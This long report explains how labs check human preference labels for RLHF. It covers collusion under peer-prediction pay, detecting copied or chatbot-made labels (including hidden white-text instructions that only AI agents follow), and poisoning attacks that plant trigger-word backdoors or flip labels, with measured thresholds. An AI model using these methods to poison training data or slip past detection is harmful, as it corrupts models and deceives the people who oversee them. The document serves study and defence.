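Each worker receives the average payment over all 99 colleagues, which is 0.63 if everyone is honest. If all 100 agree in advance to report high, each earns 0.92 without looking at the items. Members of a smaller group earn less because honest colleagues sometimes report low. Always reporting high becomes profitable for a group of 28 or more. Members who refuse to lose money even on items they privately see as low would need a group of 45.

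*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and could see the possible earnings. The workers quickly began to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than people who had no financial reason to be honest. Preference labelers would not see the possible payments as clearly, but those who share a chat group could work out much of this information from what they are paid.

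A platform can make coordination harder. Han and colleagues mention short response times, which leave workers no chance to discuss a task after seeing it. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes workers who agree to give one answer on odd-numbered tasks and the other on even-numbered ones. Random assignment and shuffled task numbers prevent this, and randomizing the side on which each answer appears prevents workers from coordinating by always choosing the left one. But labelers can also agree on a rule about the texts, such as always choosing the longer answer, which shuffling does not prevent.

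Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment specifically for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. It needs three answers to the same prompt, X, Y and Z, and three labelers who each compare a different pair. Suppose the first labeler prefers X to Y. If X is better, Z should be more likely to beat Y than to beat X. The first labeler therefore gains 2 units if the other two preferred Z to Y and X to Z, loses 2 if they preferred Y to Z and Z to X, and otherwise gets nothing. With Bradley-Terry scores of 1 for X, 0.5 for Z and 0 for Y, the first labeler earns 0.49 units on average by choosing X and loses 0.49 by choosing Y.

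Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this payment, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Labelers earn just as much if they all choose the answer they think is worse, because their reports then agree and disagree in the same places as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of mechanisms cannot make truth-telling pay strictly more than this kind of relabeling. A few tasks with known answers would reveal the reversed labels.

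The longer-answer rule is a more practical threat. Suppose all three labelers follow it, and the three lengths fall in random order. The first labeler earns 2 units when Z is of middle length and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Honest labelers earn less because their comparisons sometimes contradict one another. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that each labeler observes only their own preference.

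The usual two-way label causes another problem because it doesn't record whether a labeler thinks A is slightly better or far better. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) shows that under several well-known mechanisms, most equilibria disappear when people's judgments are finer than their reports. A labeler might then earn more by marking A only when A seems much better. Monroe proposes a mechanism with more stable equilibria.

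Chen and colleagues tested their payment rule on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening. It rewarded honest reports more than false ones, but nobody in those datasets was trying to earn the payment. Known-answer tasks have had a small trial with people paid to label preference data, and colluding labelers earn nothing for agreeing with each other. A lab choosing between the two has better reasons to start with known-answer tasks.

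### Near-identical interviews

Copying real work avoids many of the mistakes that give away a fabricator. If an interviewer duplicates a genuine interview and changes a few answers, the answers still relate to each other realistically. *Don't Get Duped* (Kuriakose and Robbins, 2015) points out that such copies can pass many standard tests, including Benford's law.

Kuriakose and Robbins proposed a measure called the maximum percent match, which is the highest share of questions on which a respondent gave the same answers as any one other respondent. If respondent A matches B on 75% of questions and C on 25%, A's maximum percent match is 75%. They treated a survey as suspect if more than 5% of its respondents had a maximum percent match above 85%.

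The 85% threshold came from simulations of 100,000 datasets, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 two-option questions. The average maximum match was 66%, and no respondent exceeded 85%. In two long-running US surveys with careful quality control, only 35 respondents exceeded 85%, less than 0.05% of the total. The researchers then applied the test to more than 1,000 public survey datasets and found that nearly one in five was suspect. Spagat's *Comment on “Don’t Get Duped”* breaks this down by country and reports that about a quarter of surveys outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached the 5% level, compared with 4% of those inside it.

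Pew Research Center, whose surveys were among those tested, disputed the method in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), arguing that honest respondents' answers can match very often, depending on the survey. The original simulation seems to have made both answers to every question equally likely. Real questions often have a popular answer, which makes matches more common. When Simmons and colleagues let the popularity of the answers vary at random, 15% of the 1,000 simulated respondents exceeded the threshold in a typical 60-question survey, and 91% did in a 20-question survey.

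Larger samples raise the share of high matches because each additional respondent is another possible match. In simulated 20-question surveys with evenly split answers, raising the sample from 500 to 2,500 increased the typical share from 10% to 40%. Having few answer options also raises it. In a set of 80 questions with two to four options, drawn from a trusted US election survey, 25% of respondents matched another respondent on more than 85% of their answers. Pew Research Center examined 367 of its international surveys in an appendix to the paper. Sample size and the number of answer options both predicted the share of high matches, but the number of questions did not, which is a little surprising because it had a strong effect in the simulations.

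Similar people also give similar answers. In a large US survey on religion, no random sample of about 1,000 respondents had more than 7% high matches, but the share was 39% among Mormons, 33% among atheists and 1% among Jews.

Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey was not necessarily fraudulent. He added that a second part of the test checks whether the maximum matches roughly follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many values, as they should in honest data. A lump of extra matches near 100% would be suspicious whatever the threshold. The Arab Barometer, a survey project that Robbins directs, had used the tool to find a small set of fabricated interviews in one country.

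Pew's results show that one threshold can't work for every survey, so "one in five" is not an estimate of how many surveys contain fraud. But the Arab Barometer case shows that looking for near-duplicates can still uncover real fabrication. The dispute did not settle the reference distribution. A reader commenting on Gelman's *can you trust international surveys* (2016) said they had tried to simulate the test without fraud but couldn't decide what honest data should look like. Gelman also complained that Kuriakose and Robbins hadn't named the suspect surveys, which kept others from checking them. Robbins said that their editors had advised against naming them for legal reasons.

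### Finding copied preference labels

A fixed threshold of 85% would fail on preference labels for the reasons Pew gave. Suppose 1,000 honest labelers each match the consensus on 75% of tasks. Two of them agree when both match it or both differ from it, so they should agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of tasks. If they all judge the same 20 tasks, about 77% of labelers will match at least one other labeler on more than 85% of the tasks by chance, but almost none will if they all judge the same 200.

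A better test compares each match rate with the rate expected by chance. Suppose two labelers agree on 80% of 200 shared tasks, when chance would produce 62.5% agreement. The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, so 80% is about 5.1 standard deviations above the chance rate. One explanation is that one labeler copied about 47% of their labels from the other and judged the rest honestly.

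A result of 5.1 standard deviations would be overwhelming evidence if the checker had already suspected these two labelers. But 1,000 labelers form 499,500 pairs, and some will agree unusually often by chance. To keep the probability of any false alarm at about 5%, the checker needs roughly 5.2 standard deviations, and this pair falls just short. An exact calculation, without the bell-curve approximation, puts the pair just over the threshold, so the case is borderline.

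Most pairs of labelers will not share 200 tasks. If each person judges 1,000 tasks drawn at random from 100,000, two people share about ten. This gives the platform some protection, since a labeler can copy a choice only from someone who has seen the same task. But a lab looking for copying must then either pay for labelers to judge a common set of tasks or focus on labelers it has some other reason to think are connected.

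The 62.5% figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each labeler matches the consensus on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. The average is still 75%, but two honest labelers now agree on 70.5% of tasks, because they depart from the consensus mostly on the same hard ones. An 80% match over 200 tasks is then only 3.3 standard deviations above the expected agreement, and about 250 of the 499,500 honest pairs would match that closely. A checker should therefore calculate the expected agreement task by task.

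**Unusual choices.** A choice shared by two labelers is stronger evidence of copying when few other labelers make it. If a fraction p of labelers makes a choice, two independent labelers both make it with probability p². If one copies the other, the probability is p, so the shared choice is 1/p times as likely under copying. This ratio is 20 for a choice that 5% of labelers make. It is close to 1 for the popular choice on an easy task, so agreement there is almost no evidence of copying.

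| Share of labelers who make the choice | Two independent labelers both make it | A labeler and a copier both make it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 20 |

If two labelers share three unusual choices, each made by only 5% of labelers, the combined likelihood ratio in favor of copying is 8,000. Over 100 easy tasks, two independent labelers would share 0.25 such choices on average, while someone who copied half of their labels would share about 2.6 with the person they copied. The checker should also count the tasks on which only one of the two made an unusual choice, because those tasks are evidence against copying.

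People can share unusual choices without copying from one another, as the Mormons in Pew's survey did. Labelers who have the same background or misread an instruction in the same way may agree on many choices that others reject. Two labelers who have never met might also agree on such choices because they use the same chatbot. A checker can partly allow for such agreement by calculating p among people with the same language, country and instructions.

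Paradata, such as submission times, can help distinguish labelers who are in contact from those who independently judge alike. A copier has to submit after the labeler being copied, so the order of submissions matters as well as the gap between them. If one labeler repeatedly finishes a task a few seconds after another, and their match rate drops when the tasks arrive in a different order or on different days, copying becomes more likely than shared taste. The platform can test this by changing the task order for one of them. Submission times are useful only if the lab can trust them, and vendor staff who copied labels in a file could invent the times as well.

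Two accounts that use the same device or home connection may belong to one person, to two people who work side by side, or to a couple who both took the job and judge separately. A shared device is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the checker can use it to choose which labelers to compare. If only 40 pairs of accounts share a device, the threshold for keeping false alarms at 5% drops from 5.2 standard deviations to about 3.0. In the full search, a pair at 3.3 would have been hard to tell apart from 250 honest pairs. Among the 40, it is above the threshold, so the platform can give the two labelers separate new tasks and see whether their agreement falls.

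## Labels produced by AI instead of people

When a labeler pastes tasks into a chatbot and enters its choices, the labels look different from random clicking. A chatbot responds mainly to the content of the answers, so it usually gets easy known-answer tasks right and tends to make the same choice when it sees a pair again. It can also write a fluent reason for every choice.

A labeler who copies a chatbot can look better than an honest one. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers that people on Prolific had judged. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to the human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. A simple agreement test would probably have rated someone who copied GPT-4 above an expert.

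Attention checks don't help much either. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, tested AI agents, which are programs that operate a web page on their own. The agents used three small language models that run on a single computer, and they passed the attention checks in every survey they completed. They also answered most questions correctly on a page that showed pairs of images with left and right shuffled.

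A lab pays a vendor to find out what people think. AI-made labels may be as good as a person's, but the lab could make them itself for much less money. If some of the labels sold as human came from a model similar to the lab's AI judge, checking the judge against them will make it seem more accurate than it is.

### When an AI label counts as fabricated

Labs and researchers also use AI labels openly, as Hahm and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. An AI label is fabricated if the record credits a labeler who never judged the answers, rather than the AI.

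Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish between people who get some help from AI and people who hand it the whole task, but note that there is no clear cutoff. A labeler who has a chatbot translate the answers and then chooses between them still gives a genuine human preference. So does one who chooses and then asks a chatbot to write up the reason, although the reason is no longer in the labeler's own words.

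An AI-written reason for a choice is weak evidence that an AI made the choice. Some people may use AI for the writing and click through the rest carelessly. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that only 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. Every chatbot the researchers tried got it right, so many of the suspected users had probably answered it themselves. A preference label made this way would still be fabricated, but by a person clicking at random rather than by an AI.

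### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Some contractors review other people's work, and an internal document tells them how to look for AI use. They must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. Contractors told Cox that they look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. The document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to tell labelers why they are suspected, since that would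 make it easier for them to hide AI use.

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company said it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse, and immediately removes people from a project when it confirms they used AI to complete a task. It didn't explain in its statement how it confirms this.

These accounts don't show how often the reviewers are wrong. People post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI produced them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but the people who reply can't check whether they are right.

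There is good evidence for keeping the signs secret. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), independent experts built agents to take a survey undetected. The tests caught the six agents built without knowledge of them every time, but never caught the one built with full knowledge. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest labeler to answer an accusation. A reviewer could address this by asking the labeler to judge a few new pairs on a live call and explain the choices.

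### How many crowd workers use AI

In the best-known early estimate, from a 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues concluded that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarize texts. Newer estimates range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform and what the researchers counted.

Xu and Malkin ran short surveys in mid-2025 and counted people who pasted outside text in a suspicious pattern or admitted using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person. They kept five that these people almost never failed, then counted online respondents who failed at least one of them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, counted only automated agents.

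| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 41% | 6% to 20% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Automated agents | 11% to 16% | 1% or less |

The lowest figure in the second row, 6% for Prolific, is not clearly higher than the 2.4% of in-person participants who failed the same tests. Prolific funded the study in the third row and built the detector it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but that outside researchers can't check it because Prolific hasn't given them access.

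Mechanical Turk is probably a poor guide to labeling vendors. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The agents in the third row gave poor answers and looked more like old-fashioned scripts than chatbots.

None of these studies covers preference labelers at a vendor. Vendors may check identities more carefully, but they may also pay enough to make cheating worthwhile. The agent that evaded every test cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. At similar costs, the agent would break even if a vendor paid about $17 an hour.

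### Written reasons

Free text currently separates people from AI better than most other signals. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each take a survey 40 times and compared the results with answers from 3,242 people. The agents' written answers differed from human ones far more than their timing or ratings did. Even a trivial question can help identify AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

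Software that detects AI text is less useful. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) used such a detector and concluded that its probabilities could not replace human judgment. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text, and worse still on text written jointly by a person and an AI. They also surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, only five had relied on a detector.

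Human readers make mistakes too. Xu and Malkin's two raters accepted 11 people flagged by pasting records or their own admissions, and suspected six flagged by neither. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the records, since nobody knew for certain who had used AI.

A labeler who uses a chatbot can avoid suspicion by asking it for a short, casual reason or by rewriting its output. Honest labelers who write formally may find suspicion harder to avoid. Pew Research Center, for example, has classified some survey answers as "probable AI" because of an overly formal style. The risk of being wrongly suspected is probably higher for people writing in a second language, who may have learned formal phrases or use a translator or grammar checker. A vendor can reduce this risk by letting labelers give reasons in the language they judge in.

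### Typing, pasting and time

The most effective single test in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged respondents who typed unusually fast or evenly, used too few keystrokes or pasted text suspiciously. It caught every commercial agent that worked alone and flagged none of the 211 in-person participants. Agents were harder to catch when a person helped them. One then passed all five tests in a third of its runs, although a flaw in the survey design may partly explain this.

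A preference label may involve no typing. A labeler can photograph the screen with a phone, ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on its choice, and the platform would record only a pause and a click.

A platform can record when a labeler copies the prompt to another window, but honest labelers do this too, perhaps to run code, look up a fact or translate a passage. In Xu and Malkin's study, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. The researchers therefore flagged only those who had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. They also tried flagging people who often switched browser tabs. This matched their other evidence for 80% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched it for 77%.

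Preventing people from pasting can backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Also, 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that some people had disabled the recording script.

Fast completion is an unreliable sign of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had relied on speed to detect it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, with a median of 607 seconds compared with 372. The difference was not statistically significant, and the platform may explain it because 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, but the result doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster. A labeler who uses AI can also wait before submitting, while an expert who spots a serious error at once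 may look suspiciously quick.

### Close agreement with an AI judge

When there is no text to examine, a checker can look for choices that resemble an AI's. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on judgments and on features of the answers, such as length and style, that AI judges tend to favor. On preference labels, the detector's F1 score was 64% for a single label and 85% for a group of 16 from the same source. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI judgments found.

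When Li and colleagues reduced the preference-strength ratings to a coarser scale, the F1 score for detecting AI labels fell from 73% to 58%. A lab should therefore check for AI labels before it converts the ratings to two-way choices for training.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues test whether a labeler agrees with other labelers more than a particular chatbot's choices can explain. A simpler method, counting how often a labeler agrees with the chatbot, is less reliable because honest labelers also agree with it on easy pairs.

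Suppose a lab has its own chatbot label every pair and looks only at pairs where the chatbot chose A. Honest labelers choose A on 70% of these pairs, and two honest labelers agree with each other on 66%. If their choices on these pairs were independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The extra 8 points come from something people notice in the answers that the chatbot's choice does not reflect.

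A labeler who copies the chatbot chooses A every time, and so agrees with honest colleagues on the 70% of pairs where they also choose A. This is more than an honest labeler agrees with those colleagues. But the copier's choices would match a colleague's choices on different pairs just as often, so the copier shows no agreement beyond chance.

To test the method, the researchers replaced some labelers in their preference data with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. The method scored a real labeler above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods, including Dawid-Skene. Some real labelers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult tasks or were also cheating.

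In that test, the lab and the copiers both used GPT-4. The correction works less well if the labeler uses a different chatbot from the lab, and a labeler who switches between several chatbots is even harder to catch. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, mixing judgments from several models reduced F1 from 99.8% to 67%. They also found that the models people like best were the hardest to distinguish from human judges, so current chatbots are probably harder to detect than the older ones in these studies. An honest labeler might be flagged for having tastes similar to the chatbot's, or for carefully following written criteria that the chatbot also follows well.

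### Hidden instructions

A platform can also hide an instruction that an AI will read but a person won't see. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a survey that included an instruction, in white text on a white background, to name hazelnut as your favorite ice cream flavor. The researchers excluded anyone who gave that answer.

How well hidden instructions detect AI agents depends on how the platform hides the text. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues put one instruction in a part of the page that the browser cuts off from view. Five of the nine agents followed it in every run, and the other four never did. Almost none followed the same kind of instruction in near-white text. A labeler who gives an AI a photograph of the screen would probably avoid both traps.

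A big advantage of this method is that a checker can calculate the risk of a false accusation. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) hides instructions in scientific manuscripts and limits the chance of wrongly flagging any review, without assumptions about how people write. A similar test could work for preference labels. The platform would hide an instruction to choose A or B, picking the letter at random each time. Honest labelers can't see the instruction, so they would match it half the time whatever their preferences. If the platform flagged only labelers who matched 15 out of 15 instructions, the chance of flagging even one of 1,000 honest labelers would be about 3%.

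This calculation fails for anyone who can read the hidden text. A blind labeler's screen reader might read it aloud, or it might appear when someone pastes the answers into a translator. Either person could reasonably mistake it for part of the task. The platform should exempt people who use such tools from this test, and keep the test labels out of the training data.

Openly asking labelers not to use AI is sometimes enough to stop an AI agent from doing the work. In one survey, Xu and Malkin asked for the opinions of real people and told participants not to use AI. Anthropic's Claude agent refused to complete it in all 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini agent refused every survey they gave it. Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30 attempts. Such a request can't wrongly flag anyone, but a labeler can get around it by giving the chatbot only the prompt and the two answers.

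## What poisoned preference labels do to a model

A labeler who pastes tasks into a chatbot usually just wants to finish faster, while someone who poisons labels wants to change what the model learns. To study how much a poisoner could achieve, researchers have altered public preference datasets, trained models on them and compared those models with ones trained on the originals. The attacker needed anywhere from 0.5% to about half of the labels, depending mainly on what they could change and what they wanted the model to do.

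### What the attacker can change

The weakest attacker controls only the labels. This could be a labeler who receives every prompt and answer from the lab, or a data manager who flips labels but leaves the texts alone.

A labeler who also writes the prompts can plant a backdoor. They put a trigger, such as an odd word, into some prompts and label the answers to those prompts dishonestly. If the attack works, the model behaves badly when a prompt contains the trigger and normally otherwise, so people who don't know the trigger see nothing unusual.

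The strongest attacker can add whole pairs or rewrite the answers in existing ones. Someone who prepares a vendor's deliveries might be able to do this, but a lab with its own copies of the answers could detect rewritten answers.

Duan and colleagues describe another attack, in which the attacker supplies pairs of images and honest people label them. One image looks normal to a person, but the software that reads images for the reward model treats it much like a picture of something else. People honestly prefer that image, and the reward model learns to favor the hidden content. Across several goals and training methods, the attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. Checking the labelers would not help, because their labels are true. However, the attacker has to know which image-reading software the lab uses.

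### A backdoor planted by a labeler

In the best-known experiment, Rando and Tramèr (2023, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*) simulated a malicious labeler who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any request that contains the word.

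The researchers used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which labelers had written prompts and picked the less harmful of two answers. They poisoned a random part of the data, then trained reward models based on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. The table shows how often each reward model gave the less harmful answer a higher score.

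| Share of labels poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 labels, cut average accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model scores the harmful answer higher in most comparisons. A 7B model that reversed all its usual judgments would score about 26%, and at 5% poisoning the reversal was nearly complete. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed even at 10% poisoning, so a lab that tested only those prompts would have seen no problem.

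A poisoned reward model doesn't always poison the model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr used poisoned reward models to train LLaMA-2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method, and tested the resulting models on 224 prompts. The backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 labels) was poisoned, and this threshold was about the same for both model sizes. PPO is harder to poison because the attacker can't write the model's answers. The model itself has to produce harmful answers to triggered prompts before the reward model can reward them.

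Running PPO over the data twice lowered the threshold to 3%, although the backdoor was weaker than the one 5% produced in a single run. Poisoning only prompts about murder also lowered it to 3%, but that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

These thresholds depend on conditions that favor the attacker. Reward model training and PPO used the same prompts, including the triggered ones. If a lab used separate prompts for reinforcement learning, the main model might never be trained on the trigger and so never learn to respond to it. Also, nobody checked the labels, and the answers came from models other than the one under attack.

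The backdoor may also have been easier to notice than the scores suggest. Rando and Tramèr measured harmfulness with a clean reward model, and its scores did not decline on ordinary prompts. But in several printed examples, the models trained with 10% poisoned data answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with just an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, but a person testing the model would probably wonder about it.

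### Backdoors through DPO

With DPO, poisoned labels train the main model directly. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the same data with three 7B models. They concluded that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough with DPO, compared with at least 4% with PPO.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the 0.5% attack used pairs selected for their influence on training. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned models' answers were, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for a LLaMA-2 model on triggered prompts:

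| Poisoned pairs | After 2 passes through the data | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Poisoning randomly chosen preference pairs had almost no effect at 0.5% of the data, and the researchers estimated that an attack needs 4% to 5%, about the same as for PPO. Poisoning selected pairs at 0.5% had the same effect as poisoning random pairs at 4%, but only after five passes over the training data.

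An ordinary labeler could not make this selection, because it requires the whole dataset and a copy of the model already trained on clean data. Mistral and Gemma also shared only 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, and LLaMA-2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who practiced on an open model might therefore choose the wrong pairs for a lab's own model. The 0.5% result is relevant mainly to someone inside the lab, or to a lab that trains an open model on a vendor's data.

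In newer experiments, DPO has transmitted backdoors with varying success. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the pairs used to train a small model that answers questions about images. On one task, the model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, while its accuracy on clean questions stayed around 85%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. Both models did this more often on new prompts, but the effect was partial.

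The limited effect in the second study may reflect how DPO works. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, but both can remain improbable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested whether the models had learned to favor the poisoned answers over the alternatives, and concluded that this preference carried over only partly to the answers they generated.

### The same attack on 22 models

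In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can also rewrite answers. The researchers poisoned 3% of a dataset by adding a short trigger question to the prompts and rewriting the chosen answers to mention a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. They trained 22 open models with DPO and measured how much more often each mentioned the name when the trigger was present.

Averaged over four names, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for one model to 82 for another. It also varied by name within a single model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often. The trigger made as much difference as the name. When the trigger was an out-of-place word instead of an ordinary question, the same model mentioned Tesla 97 points more often. A single success rate for "3% poisoned data" would therefore be of little use for predicting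 the effect of a particular attack.

In a second attack, Fu and colleagues added the trigger to 5% of the prompts in another dataset and flipped their labels, without rewriting any responses, so that the model would learn to give worse answers when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points. The paper gives starting scores for only some of the models, and those were around 63. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points. When the trigger was absent, both attacks usually changed a model's behavior by about 2% or less.

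The researchers also varied the poisoned share and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose roughly linearly with it. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, by their equation, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically, but by their equation very small amounts would have little effect. The predicted frequency is 0.25% at 1% poisoning, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The equation also can't hold everywhere, since the version for one Qwen model gives a frequency of 140% at 5% poisoning.

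A backdoor may also respond to triggers that are not in the training data. In one test, prompts ended with the current year, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only those dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in training. Searching the data for the exact trigger would therefore miss part of what the model had learned.

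### Attacks that change only labels

An attacker who can't edit the prompts can't insert a trigger, but can still try to make the model worse in general. This takes far more labels. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without a trigger, flipping the most influential 25% had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Poisoning randomly chosen pairs with a trigger did more harm than flipping selected pairs without one.

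Changing only the labels can have a large effect if the attacker's goal is simple. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used an earlier method that flips labels to make a model's answers longer. With 5% of labels flipped, answers from three models became 25% to 44% longer on average on one dataset and 55% to 163% longer on another. If long and short answers would otherwise win equally often, flipping 5% of labels in favor of length makes longer answers win 55% of comparisons. Training can act on this small bias everywhere because it applies to nearly every prompt.

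Kusaka and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of label flips that would produce a given change. They treat the reward model's score as a weighted sum of *n* features of the answer. For each feature, they multiply the difference between the two answers in a pair by the probability that labelers prefer the first answer, then add up the results across all pairs. These *n* totals determine what the reward model learns, so two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

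If length is the only feature, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 400 words has the same effect as flipping four pairs whose answers differ by 100. An attacker with many pairs and few features can produce the same total effect in many ways, and can choose the one that needs the fewest flips. In tests on artificial data, this choice began to save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The theory also shows that adding features never reduces the number of flips an attack needs, as long as the features stay fixed during training.

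On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% but also weakened the attack. For one model, 30% fewer flips cut the increase in length from 55% to 27%. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features. The theory assumes that the attacker knows the whole labeled dataset and that training finds the best possible reward model, so it describes a worst case for the lab.

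*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes DPO in a similar way. It starts from the fact that flipping the label on a given pair always changes training by the same amount, however far apart the model scores the two answers. This follows from the logistic loss. In the earlier example of a 1-point gap, a flip replaces a push of 0.27 with one of 0.73 in the opposite direction, a change of 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. With a 3-point gap, the pushes would be 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1.

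The attacker therefore needs to flip a set of pairs whose fixed shifts add up to the change they want. If the honest labels push away from the target model with a total size of *G*, and each flip can supply at most *b*, the attack needs at least *G*/*b* flips. For some datasets and targets, Yang and colleagues can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will work. This happens, for example, when the shifts point in many different directions and so can't add up to a large push.

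Finding the smallest set of label flips is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on at most 401 real comparisons, in cases they had set up so that 7 or 10 flips would succeed. The methods could find those flips, and the retrained model ended up close to the target. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how many flips an attack on a large model would need.

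### Why added data may have to be plentiful

*G* is a sum over all the honest pairs, so it tends to grow with the dataset. If a lab collects ten times as many honest labels of the same kind, an attacker with the same target will need about ten times as many flips, so the required share of flipped labels stays the same.

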